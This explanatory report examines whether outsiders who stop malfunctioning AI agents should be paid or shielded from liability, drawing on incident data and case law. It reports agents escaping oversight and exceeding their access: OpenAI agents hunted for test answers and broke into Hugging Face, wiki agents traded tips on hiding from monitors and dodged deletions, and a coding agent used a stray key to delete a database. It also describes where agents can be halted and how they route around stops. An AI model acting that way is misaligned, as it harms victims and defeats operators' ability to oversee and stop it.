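# Rewarding and Protecting Outsiders Who Stop Failing AI Systems

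## What is an outside intervention, and why might no one attempt it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little human supervision, for example by sending messages, editing databases or placing orders. When an agent malfunctions, its operator, the person or firm that runs it, is ordinarily responsible for stopping it. But sometimes the operator is asleep, unaware of the problem or unknown, and an outsider is best placed to act. This raises the question of whether lawmakers should pay such outsiders, shield them from lawsuits, or do both. Maritime law has long rewarded volunteers who save ships, many legislatures protect people who give emergency first aid, and software companies pay strangers who report security flaws. No one appears to have published a comparable scheme for people who stop AI agents, so applying these practices to AI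 relies on analogy.

In a hypothetical case, a small company runs an agent that matches invoices to payments. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent starts replacing correct bank details with wrong ones in the supplier records of forty other firms. Nobody answers the operator's phone, and its support address sends an automatic reply promising an answer on Monday. A security researcher in another country, looking into the odd traffic out of curiosity, finds the agent's control page open to the internet with no password and a stop button on it. She has never heard of the company. Pressing the button will probably stop the overwriting, but it may also interrupt a payroll run, and she may be committing a crime.

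The main parts of this story have happened, though not all in one case. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June 2026, and that nobody noticed them until late August. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that some of the edits appeared under a copy of an administrator's name with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike.

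The problem of an unreachable operator has also come up in practice. Earlier in 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. When The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active on the code-sharing site GitHub and no one had claimed it. The operator later came forward and, by Shambaugh's account as summarised by the Longterm Wiki, had let the agent run for six days after the attack appeared. Finding the operator might therefore not have been enough to stop the agent.

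An outside intervener is someone who acts to stop or contain an operator's system without having a prior duty to that operator. Containment means cutting off the system's ability to cause further harm, whether or not it shuts down. If all forty firms in the invented case cancelled the agent's passwords, the agent would keep running but could no longer access their records.

Journalists and politicians often call such agents "rogue". The word appears in the ABC News headline *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) and in the title of a US Senate subcommittee hearing that autumn. Others object to it. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sees humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins,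 2026) makes much the same complaint, and Glyn Moody, in Techdirt, calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that a capable agent, unlike a train or boiler, can work around the mechanism meant to stop it. That is a reason not to call the agent "failing", but the choice of word affects who pays. If people treat the agent as an independent wrongdoer, a rescuer has nobody to bill. "Failing" implies that the system still has an operator, without settling whose fault the failure was.

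### Who might step in

Four kinds of people might stop a system like the invoice agent, and each faces different legal and personal incentives.

A victim defending its own systems has the strongest case for acting. It can cancel passwords, block traffic or take its database offline without asking anyone, and it has good reason to, because the losses are its own. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defended its systems in July 2026 against an intrusion whose source it did not know. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's parent organisation, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the Foundation discovered this itself and carried the burden. But a victim usually has no reason to act outside its own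 systems. A firm that locks the invoice agent out at 2:15 has solved its own problem, even though thirty-nine other firms are still exposed to the agent.

A provider that controls a chokepoint, such as a hosting company, cloud company or payment processor, can do much more with a single command. Its contract with the operator often allows it to suspend a customer who causes harm, but it is an outsider in the sense that it has not promised to supervise the customer's agent. It has more incentive to wait than to act, because a mistaken suspension loses a paying customer and may bring a claim for breach of contract, while a correct one earns the provider very little.

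A stranger who reaches into the operator's own system, like the researcher with her finger over the button, has the worst legal position of the four, since computer-access law may treat her entry as an offence whatever her motive. She also knows the least about the system she is changing. Operators have reason to fear helpful strangers, because a saboteur could use any stop that is open to every rescuer. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

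The fourth kind is the bystander at a physical machine, who often has permission to stop it and an obvious button to press, but may still not act. Before dawn on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days after a transit employee halted the machine. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, but riders were allowed to press the button both times and lost nothing by doing so, so the difference seems to be that people knew about it the second time.

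Publicizing a way to stop a system can also invite misuse. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranksters would press them, and an abrupt stop can make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after one of its escalators strangled a rider.

### Where a running agent can be halted

An AI agent is made up of parts that often run on machines belonging to different companies. The most important are the model and the program around it. The model produces text, including requests such as "send this email", and the program holds the passwords and carries out the requests. If the model produces a refusal to shut down, that text has no effect until a program acts on it. Ordinary measures such as cancelling a password or closing an account can therefore work whatever the model produces.

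Perez identifies six sites at which someone could halt an agent:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which generates the output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Operator | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | Operator or cloud company | Someone, or some other program, can start it again elsewhere |
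| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already under way |
| The computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Existing export controls cover who acquires chips, not whether the chips run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere persist, and the logs may be lost |

The list is not exhaustive. Perez adds in a note that the channel a group of agents uses to exchange messages can also be a halting site.

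The researcher's button would act on the program's server, so it would stop the program for only a few minutes if the operator has set it to restart automatically on another machine. A victim, who is on the receiving end of the agent's tool calls, can refuse it access, but the agent may then turn to a different service. Cutting the power looks like the surest method, but it may destroy the records that would later show what went wrong, or show that the person who cut the power was right to do so. In some deployments, a lasting halt needs permissions held by several parties, so no single party can stop the agent for good.

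At some sites there may be no outside company to call. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the tooling behind the agent that attacked him is open source and can use open-source models, so no central actor can impose limits on it. An operator who runs both the program and the model on a home computer controls everything in the table above except the services the agent visits, the internet connection and the electricity.

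Stopping the agent, at any site, does not reverse what it has already done. Messages stay sent, payments stay made, and the forty firms still have the wrong bank details in their files on Monday. Sometimes all the harm happens before anyone could react. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its credentials. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Stopping the agent a minute later would have saved nothing on that volume. An outsider's intervention helps most when damage accumulates over hours, as in the invoice case, and hardly at all when the damage happens all at once.

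Stopping a system can also cause damage. Operators of chemical plants shut them down in a fixed order because an abrupt stop can release pressure or heat that the running process keeps under control. Similarly, an AI agent stopped between two linked steps can leave a payment recorded but never sent. The operator may know when it is safe to stop the system, but an outsider almost certainly does not.

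### Why the button may go unpressed

Suppose the invoice agent will do $5,000 of damage at each of the forty firms before Monday, or $200,000 in all. Stopping it takes the researcher a few hours of work, worth $500. It also has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the payroll run and causing $20,000 of damage, an expected loss of $2,000. For everyone taken together, stopping the agent is clearly worthwhile, because it prevents $200,000 of damage at an expected cost of $2,500.

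She herself saves nothing by pressing the button, because none of the forty firms is hers, and she gives up $500 of work. If she puts the chance of a lawsuit at 2 percent and the cost of fighting and settling it at $200,000, her expected legal cost is another $4,000. She can therefore expect to end up $4,500 worse off than if she had gone to bed.

Let *B* be the total harm a stop would prevent, *b* the part of that harm that would have fallen on the intervener, *c* the intervener's costs, *d* the expected damage from the stop itself, and *l* the intervener's expected legal loss. The stop is worth making when *B* > *c* + *d*, but a purely self-interested person makes it only when *b* > *c* + *l*. The incentive problem is the gap between these two conditions, and it is widest when *b* is a small fraction of *B*. A victim who can lock the agent out for $200 and save $5,000 will do so, but the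 other $195,000 of damage still occurs. The forty firms would willingly pool their money to hire the researcher, but they do not know about her or one another, and their offices are closed.

Rescuers in very different trades face a version of this problem. *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (Landes and Posner, 1978) examines them together in an economic study of law and altruism. The arithmetic above leaves out altruism, which is common. Perez cites research on security-camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But people probably don't feel the same pull towards forty sets of supplier records, because they can't see a wrong bank detail the way they can see a man being beaten.

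Three remedies address different parts of this calculation. Cost recovery repays what the intervener spent or lost, and nothing more. The researcher would get back her $500 but still face $4,000 of legal risk. Immunity is a legal rule that bars or limits claims against an intervener for harm done while helping. Complete immunity would remove the $4,000 risk, but she would still be out $500. With both, she would break even, which may be enough for someone who already has the control page open, but gives nobody a reason to be watching at two in the morning. A reward does give people a reason to watch, because it is a payment above the intervener's costs, meant to encourage future interventions. Without immunity, persuading her with money alone would require covering her costs and adding a reward of more than $4,000.

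Each remedy has side effects. Immunity gives the researcher less reason to avoid collateral harm, such as disrupting a payroll run, so lawmakers usually end it at gross negligence, meaning carelessness far below ordinary standards. Cost recovery distorts behaviour less, but an operator that cannot be reached in an emergency may also be unable to pay. A reward can tempt operators to rely on outsiders for overnight monitoring and tempt a dishonest rescuer to cause the emergency.

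No single remedy will suit everyone. A hosting company that fears a claim from its own customer would probably value immunity far more than a few thousand dollars. A victim that has spent a week cleaning its database mostly wants its costs back. It is hard to see how immunity, a reward or reimbursement would have helped the riders on the escalator.

All three also leave open whether the researcher has legal authority to intervene. A rule that bars the operator from suing her does not stop a prosecutor from charging her, and she would struggle to collect a reward for an act that remains a crime. Perez argues that with agents, the party who sees the danger, the party with legal authority to stop the system and the party with the technical means to do it may all be different. Paying the researcher helps only if the law lets her stop the system herself or if someone at the hosting company answers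 her call.

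## Who has stopped failing autonomous systems so far?

In most recorded cases, nobody stopped the system. The best numbers come from Perez, whose study also supplied the six halting sites. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms involving AI, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. He set aside 80 incidents from the May 2026 catalog to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer them for the other 1,400. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80 percent, nothing interrupted the system.

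He defines a stop narrowly. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, who had a scrape and minor bruising. The robot resumed its patrol once the path was clear, and the mall docked its robots within days. He does not count this as a stop, because the harm was over before the mall acted.

In the other 241 incidents, something stopped the system while it was doing harm. The most common kind of stop was a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its own product, which accounted for 76 cases. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud companies cut off 34 systems. Technical cut-offs inside the system, the popular idea of a "kill switch", accounted for only 32.

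How many of these stops came from outsiders is unknown. Perez recorded who triggered each stop, but he did not measure how well the two models agreed on this, and he gives no total for people unconnected with the operator. Stops by outsiders are most likely to be among the 34 infrastructure cut-offs, which make up under 3 percent of all the incidents. A developer withdrawing its own product is not an outsider, and agencies and courts already have the power to act and are paid for their work.

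### Missing authority and missing buttons

Perez also asked whether each system could have been stopped, and he found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in every incident. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone could have activated a stop but nobody did. In the other 632, no stop was available. In 506 of those, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make somebody else use it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

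Few of the 506 seem to involve a willing rescuer who held back for fear of a lawsuit, so they are a weaker argument for immunity than they first appear. Perez's typical example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after researchers documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, because no institution had the job of suspending it. A stranger could not have switched it off, with or without a reward. Perez also puts deepfakes and other fabricated media that spread through online platforms on the legal side of the count. He does this by convention, because he thinks the main thing missing is a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He concedes that another reader might call many of them technical gaps.

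The proportions are reversed for agents. Perez counts 120 incidents as agentic, including those with driverless cars and patrol robots. A stop was possible but absent in 35 of them, and the missing piece was technical in 30 of those. Fifteen of those 30 involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents.

Money and legal protection make people more willing to stop a failing system, but they don't provide a way to stop it. In those 30 incidents, a bystander guaranteed a reward and complete immunity still couldn't have stopped the system unless the prospect of payment had led someone to build a stopping mechanism beforehand. That is possible, but an operator can build one far more easily than a stranger can, so Perez begins his reform proposals with a duty to maintain one.

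Rewards look more promising for a second group of agentic incidents, the 47 in which a stop was available but nobody used it. Something stopped 38 of the 120 agentic systems (about 32 percent), compared with 18 percent of the non-agentic ones. Of the 82 that were not stopped, 35 had no stop in place, which leaves 47. Perez does not print the figure of 47, but it follows from those he does. If better incentives would have made a difference anywhere, it was probably in some of these incidents. It is hard to guess how many, because "available" means only that some actor could have triggered the stop, and rewarding outsiders would not have helped if that actor was the operator.

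These findings depend on judgments that the two models often made differently. In 80 percent of the retained incidents, they agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first judgment and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But there is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and Perez warns that the labels for autonomy are among his least reliable. He settled the disputed agentic and physical cases himself. When he rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which both models had agreed, he changed the coding in five.

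The catalog also covers only what people report. People are less likely to report a stop that quietly prevents harm, so the 80 percent figure probably exaggerates how rarely people stop AI systems in general. The distortion may be worse for outsiders, because a stranger who shuts down somebody else's agent without permission has a good reason to tell no one.

### What the interveners spent and received

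The incident counts don't show what people lost by stopping a system, but individual cases give some idea. In the table, "none reported" means that the accounts discussed below mention no such payment or claim, which doesn't prove that there was none.

| Case | Who acted | On whose system | Cost to them | Payment | Claim against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim's security team | Its own | Investigation and rebuilding, no figure published | Asked for $100 million of computing power; none reported | None reported |
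| German-language wiki, June 2026 | The wiki's moderators | Their own | Time spent deleting pages | None reported | None reported |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2022 | A police officer | The operator's car | Police time | None reported | None reported |
| Parked oil train, Quebec, 2013 | Firefighters | The railway's locomotive | Firefighters' time | None reported | None reported |

### The defenders at Hugging Face

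The most thoroughly documented of these emergencies happened at Hugging Face. Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into part of its production systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, flagged the compromise. Staff closed the way in, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alert system so that serious warnings reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

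Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, does not name the agents' operator because the company did not know who it was or which model the agents ran on. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. It notified Hugging Face and went public on July 21. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, and had gone looking for the test's answers.

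So the victim had contained the intrusion and published an account of it four days before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. OpenAI had had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, the company opened a security incident, repaired the service and then resumed the tests. The people leading that response did not realize how significant the messages were. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later said that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

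Hugging Face protected itself but did not stop the agents. From July 13 to July 19, they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and ended up with administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began halting the test runs only on July 19. The firm that locks out the invoice agent at 2:15 also leaves the agent running, because it has no motive to do more. But even with a reward on offer, Hugging Face could not have switched the agents off, because they ran on another company's machines, and it would not have known which company to call.

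Its most immediate difficulty was getting a language model to analyze the records of more than 17,000 actions by the agents. The commercial models the defenders first tried blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The defenders switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own hardware. By their account, they finished in hours what would usually take days. A smaller victim might not have the hardware or staff to do that. Vetting defenders in advance, so that commercial models accept their requests, might help such a victim more than a payment months later.

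In its disclosure, Hugging Face thanks the teams who responded around the clock but does not say what their work cost. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI, the operator, had spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation by early August. Three infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have diverted computing power from its research budget instead of spending extra.

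### The $100 million request

OpenAI does not appear to have paid Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue wrote on July 25 that he had met OpenAI executives. He had asked the company to release the full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defenses. When The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared a few days later, OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and Delangue had not sued.

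OpenAI offered Hugging Face help in kind. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted the company to a program that gives approved defenders access to its models' security capabilities, and that the two companies were investigating together. In August it published a technical report, alongside an independent investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. On November 18, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) still described the hacked company as the one that pays for the cleanup.

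Delangue's figure fits neither cost recovery nor an ordinary reward. He did not present it as a bill for staff time and rebuilt machines, and the computing power would have gone to a wide community of developers. He justified the sum by calling the event "unprecedented". Some security researchers instead blamed a badly configured test environment. The Next Web notes that this difference matters a great deal, because one company's mistake might call for an apology, while a new kind of danger might justify a fund. OpenAI also had a reason to refuse regardless of the merits, since paying would have set a price for an accident that is likely to happen again. The two sides had little to bargain over except publicity, because there was no agreed rule for calculating what a victim-rescuer deserves.

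There is also no sign that OpenAI paid the others. During the same episode, the agents had also used an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform, and had entered four accounts on four services. OpenAI said in July that it would notify the services' owners, but did not mention compensation. By early October it had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. To pay even a modest amount to each organization that had contained an agent, OpenAI would have needed a way to distinguish them from those that an agent had merely visited.

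The lawsuits that followed targeted the operator. In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the intrusion (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to prevent the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the intrusion as one of at least 80 incidents and argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. But the state is seeking stronger safeguards and civil penalties, which normally go to the government, so even a complete victory might not reimburse Hugging Face for its own expenses.

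Hugging Face faced little obvious legal danger, because it had worked on its own servers and was the complainant. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, though Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

### Moderators against 15,000 edits

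The moderators of the German-language programming wiki that OpenAI agents edited that spring had far fewer resources. They began deleting the edited pages in June, although researchers didn't recognize what the edits were until late August. Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that the agents had used the pages to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. After the deletions started, one agent posted directions to a backup page where the others could continue.

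The moderators could only clean up after the agents. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. This was a clue to who the operator was, but anyone can choose such a name. The activity ended abruptly after visitors connected with known OpenAI addresses came to the site. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the operator stopped the agents.

Cost recovery would have given the moderators some compensation for their time if they had kept a record of it, but it would not have made them more effective in June. For that they needed someone at OpenAI who could check whether the accounts were genuine and shut the agents down. Other people in their position had even less recourse. In a second report two days later, Fortune (2026) described a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, on which agents had made close to 30 edits between May and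 July. The agents' traffic also left one user's access key in a publicly visible log at Vanderbilt University. For intrusions that small, hiring a lawyer to recover the money would cost more than the cleanup. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, the EU is investigating.

### When the machine is in the street

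People with public authority also try to stop physical machines, but their authority can be insufficient too. In 2022 a police officer in San Francisco pulled over a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise, and the car drove off. The officer had the authority to stop the car but no reliable way to keep it stopped. Perez attributes the eventual stop to a technical cut-off inside the car's system. Of the 1,213 episodes, he classes this as one of only two in which a system resisted being stopped. The other involved Grok, a chatbot that kept bringing up a political topic unprompted despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

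A regulator can act on a whole fleet at once, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. A suspension can prevent later injuries, but protecting someone in front of a moving car requires a control that a police officer or firefighter can find and use within seconds, without being offered a reward.

They also need to know what the control will do. On the night of July 5, 2013, in an accident that did not involve AI, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an unattended oil train parked on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. Perez recounts that firefighters shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. They did not know that the engineer had set too few hand brakes, or that the running locomotive maintained pressure in the air brakes that were helping to hold the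 train. The pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed. The fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

Paying rescuers as soon as the flames were out would have rewarded that stop. But if they had been liable for whatever followed, the law would have ruined people who had done what the railway told them. Canadian regulators instead changed how railways must secure parked trains, which put the burden on the companies that know how the brakes work.

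The firefighters and the police officer were doing their jobs, and the moderators and Hugging Face's staff were defending their own property. None of them was a private stranger accessing an operator's system, as the researcher with the open control page would be. Such interventions may be rare because people fear legal trouble, or they may already be happening and go unreported for the same reason.

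## What does existing law do to and for an outsider who steps in?

The legal risk to an outsider depends mostly on whose machine she touches. A firm may legally cancel the invoice agent's password to the firm's own database almost everywhere. The researcher who presses the stop button on the operator's control page could be prosecuted, and the operator and its customers could sue her. If the stop works, she might recover her expenses under some old doctrines, but judges and jurists developed these for cases like unconscious patients and collapsing houses, and she could rarely recover more than her costs.

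### Entering the operator's system

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The researcher might have a defense, because the control page had no password. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court doubted that visiting a web page open to everyone is access "without authorization". But hiQ was copying profiles that people had published for others to read, whereas a company that leaves a control page open has probably made a mistake.

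Her conduct better fits another offense in the same Act, knowingly sending a command that intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorization. The missing password doesn't help her here, because prosecutors don't have to prove unauthorized access. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and a stop button makes a program unavailable. The maximum sentence for a first offense is ten years if the resulting losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses include whatever the operator reasonably spends on investigating and restoring its system, so they could reach $5,000 even if the payroll run was unharmed.

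Congress exempted police and intelligence agencies from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but made no exception for rescuers. The Justice Department's policy is not to charge people for good-faith security research, but halting a stranger's payments program may not count as research.

Paying the researcher could make her legal position worse. The maximum sentence for a first offense of obtaining information through unauthorized access rises from one year to five if the offender acted for "private financial gain". A court that convicts someone under the Act must also order her to forfeit any proceeds. If a legislature offered a reward for stopping agents without amending the Act, a rescuer who acted for the reward might get a longer sentence and have to forfeit the reward.

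Prosecutors may also become more eager to bring such cases. Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize computer-crime cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. That description would also fit a researcher who sent her own AI agent to press the button, though the drafters presumably had attackers in mind.

She would be no safer under British law. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to do something to a computer that she knows is unauthorized, if she intends to impair a program or is reckless about impairing one. The maximum sentence is again ten years. Under section 1, access that she knows is unauthorized is an offense by itself, even if there is no password to get past. British courts can try her if either she or the computer was in the country, and the American Act covers computers abroad that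 affect American commerce, so a single act could break both countries' laws.

The operator could sue her as well. The American Act gives a civil claim to anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation, generally once the losses reach $5,000. But the forty firms could hardly use the Act against the operator, even though they stand to lose ten times what a ruined payroll run would cost. The Act's offenses require intention or knowledge, and the operator did not know what its agent was doing. Congress also ruled out suits under the Act over negligently designed software.

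Older property law depends more on whether the intervention did harm. Trespass to chattels is the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, and American courts have applied it to computers. In the leading decision, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel engineer, Kourosh Hamidi, had sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employee addresses over 21 months. Intel's computers worked normally throughout. The California Supreme Court held that Intel had no claim, because the tort requires actual or threatened harm to the property or to the owner's use of it, and a momentary loss of use doesn't count. By that standard, the operator would have little basis to sue if its program restarted within a minute, but would have a claim if the intervention ruined a payroll run.

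The operator's customers might sue over the payroll run too. Negligence law would probably not help them, since American courts generally refuse to compensate people who lose only money because of damage to somebody else's property. The California court mentioned interference with contract as a separate claim, but that usually requires a defendant who knew of the contract and either meant to disrupt it or was almost certain to, and the researcher had never heard of the company. The customers' best chance may be the computer-crime statute, because a federal appeals court held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that people other than the computer's owner can sue under it.

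### Blocking an agent on one's own system

A firm that blocks the agent on its own system avoids nearly all of this, because it sends no command to the operator's computer. In *Intel v. Hamidi* the California Supreme Court explained that an owner can't sue over harmless meddling partly because the law already lets owners use reasonable force to prevent it.

An outsider may be legally allowed to block an automated system and still fail to stop it. In 1999 software belonging to Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, was visiting eBay about 100,000 times a day to copy its listings. By the end of November eBay had blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge switched to proxy servers, which hide where traffic comes from, and eBay could not block those without the risk of shutting out genuine customers. eBay sued, and Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, ordered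 the visits to stop. By eBay's figures, they made up no more than about 1.5 percent of the load on its listing servers. The judge gave more weight to the danger that other companies would do the same if he allowed it, an argument that fits swarms of AI agents fairly well. But the order came six months after the blocking had failed, which would be too late to stop the invoice agent, since it needs only a weekend to do its damage.

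The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also expressly authorizes blocking. According to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may use a "defensive measure" on its own system to protect its rights or property, or on another company's system with that company's written consent. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) exclude from that term anything that destroys, disables, breaks into or substantially harms a system whose owner has not consented. This doesn't help the researcher, because an operator that doesn't answer its phone won't give written consent.

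Even the firm has only limited protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over monitoring a system or sharing information about threats in the ways the Act allows. It doesn't include operating a defensive measure, so although the firm is allowed to block, it has no guarantee that a court will promptly dismiss a suit over doing so.

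The sharing provisions may be more useful in the invoice case. The firm that locks the agent out at 2:15 could warn the other thirty-nine, if it knew who they were, with protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims, but it has no duty to do so. It is also unclear whether the invoice agent is a "cybersecurity threat". The definition requires an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its data, and an agent that malfunctions while using a valid password may not qualify.

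These protections keep lapsing. The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress then passed a series of short extensions (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). The Act expired again on January 30, 2026, and Congress renewed it four days later (Orrick, 2026, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*). A stopgap now keeps it in force until December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks and utilities want it to run until 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A House spending bill introduced on December 8 would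 extend the Act once more (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). If the Act expired, companies would have more reason to hesitate before sharing warnings, but a firm could still block agents on its own system, because that right doesn't come from the Act.

Leaving a message for the agent falls somewhere between blocking and entering. Agents read the pages and records they work on, so a victim could put a message in its own database telling the agent to stop or to email its operator. The message would be on the victim's own system, and the agent would retrieve it. But if the victim wrote it to shut the agent down, a prosecutor could call it a command that intentionally causes damage to the operator's system. Asking the agent to notify its operator looks much safer than telling it to delete itself.

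### When an emergency excuses the damage

Tort law has long excused some people who damage property in an emergency. If the danger threatens a whole community, the defense is public necessity, and the person who acts owes nothing. During a fire in San Francisco on Christmas Eve 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, ordered a house destroyed to keep the flames from spreading. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court refused to make him pay for the house.

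If the danger threatens only particular people, the defense is private necessity, which protects the actor less. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

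Losses of $200,000 across forty firms probably don't amount to a public disaster, though an agent disabling a hospital's computers might. If a court treated the researcher like the shipowner, she would be entitled to press the button but would owe $20,000 if the payroll run failed. The shipowner paid $500 after saving its own ship, but she would be paying to save other people's supplier records.

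There is a good argument that *Vincent* doesn't fit her case, because the operator's own agent caused this emergency, whereas the dock owner did nothing to cause the storm. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, someone who enters land in an emergency doesn't have to pay for the damage they do if the landowner's own wrongful conduct created the danger. Courts have also long held that a farmer who kills a dog that is attacking his sheep doesn't have to pay for the dog. If judges extended those rules to computers, what the researcher owed would depend on whether the operator had been careless, which she can't know at 2 a.m.

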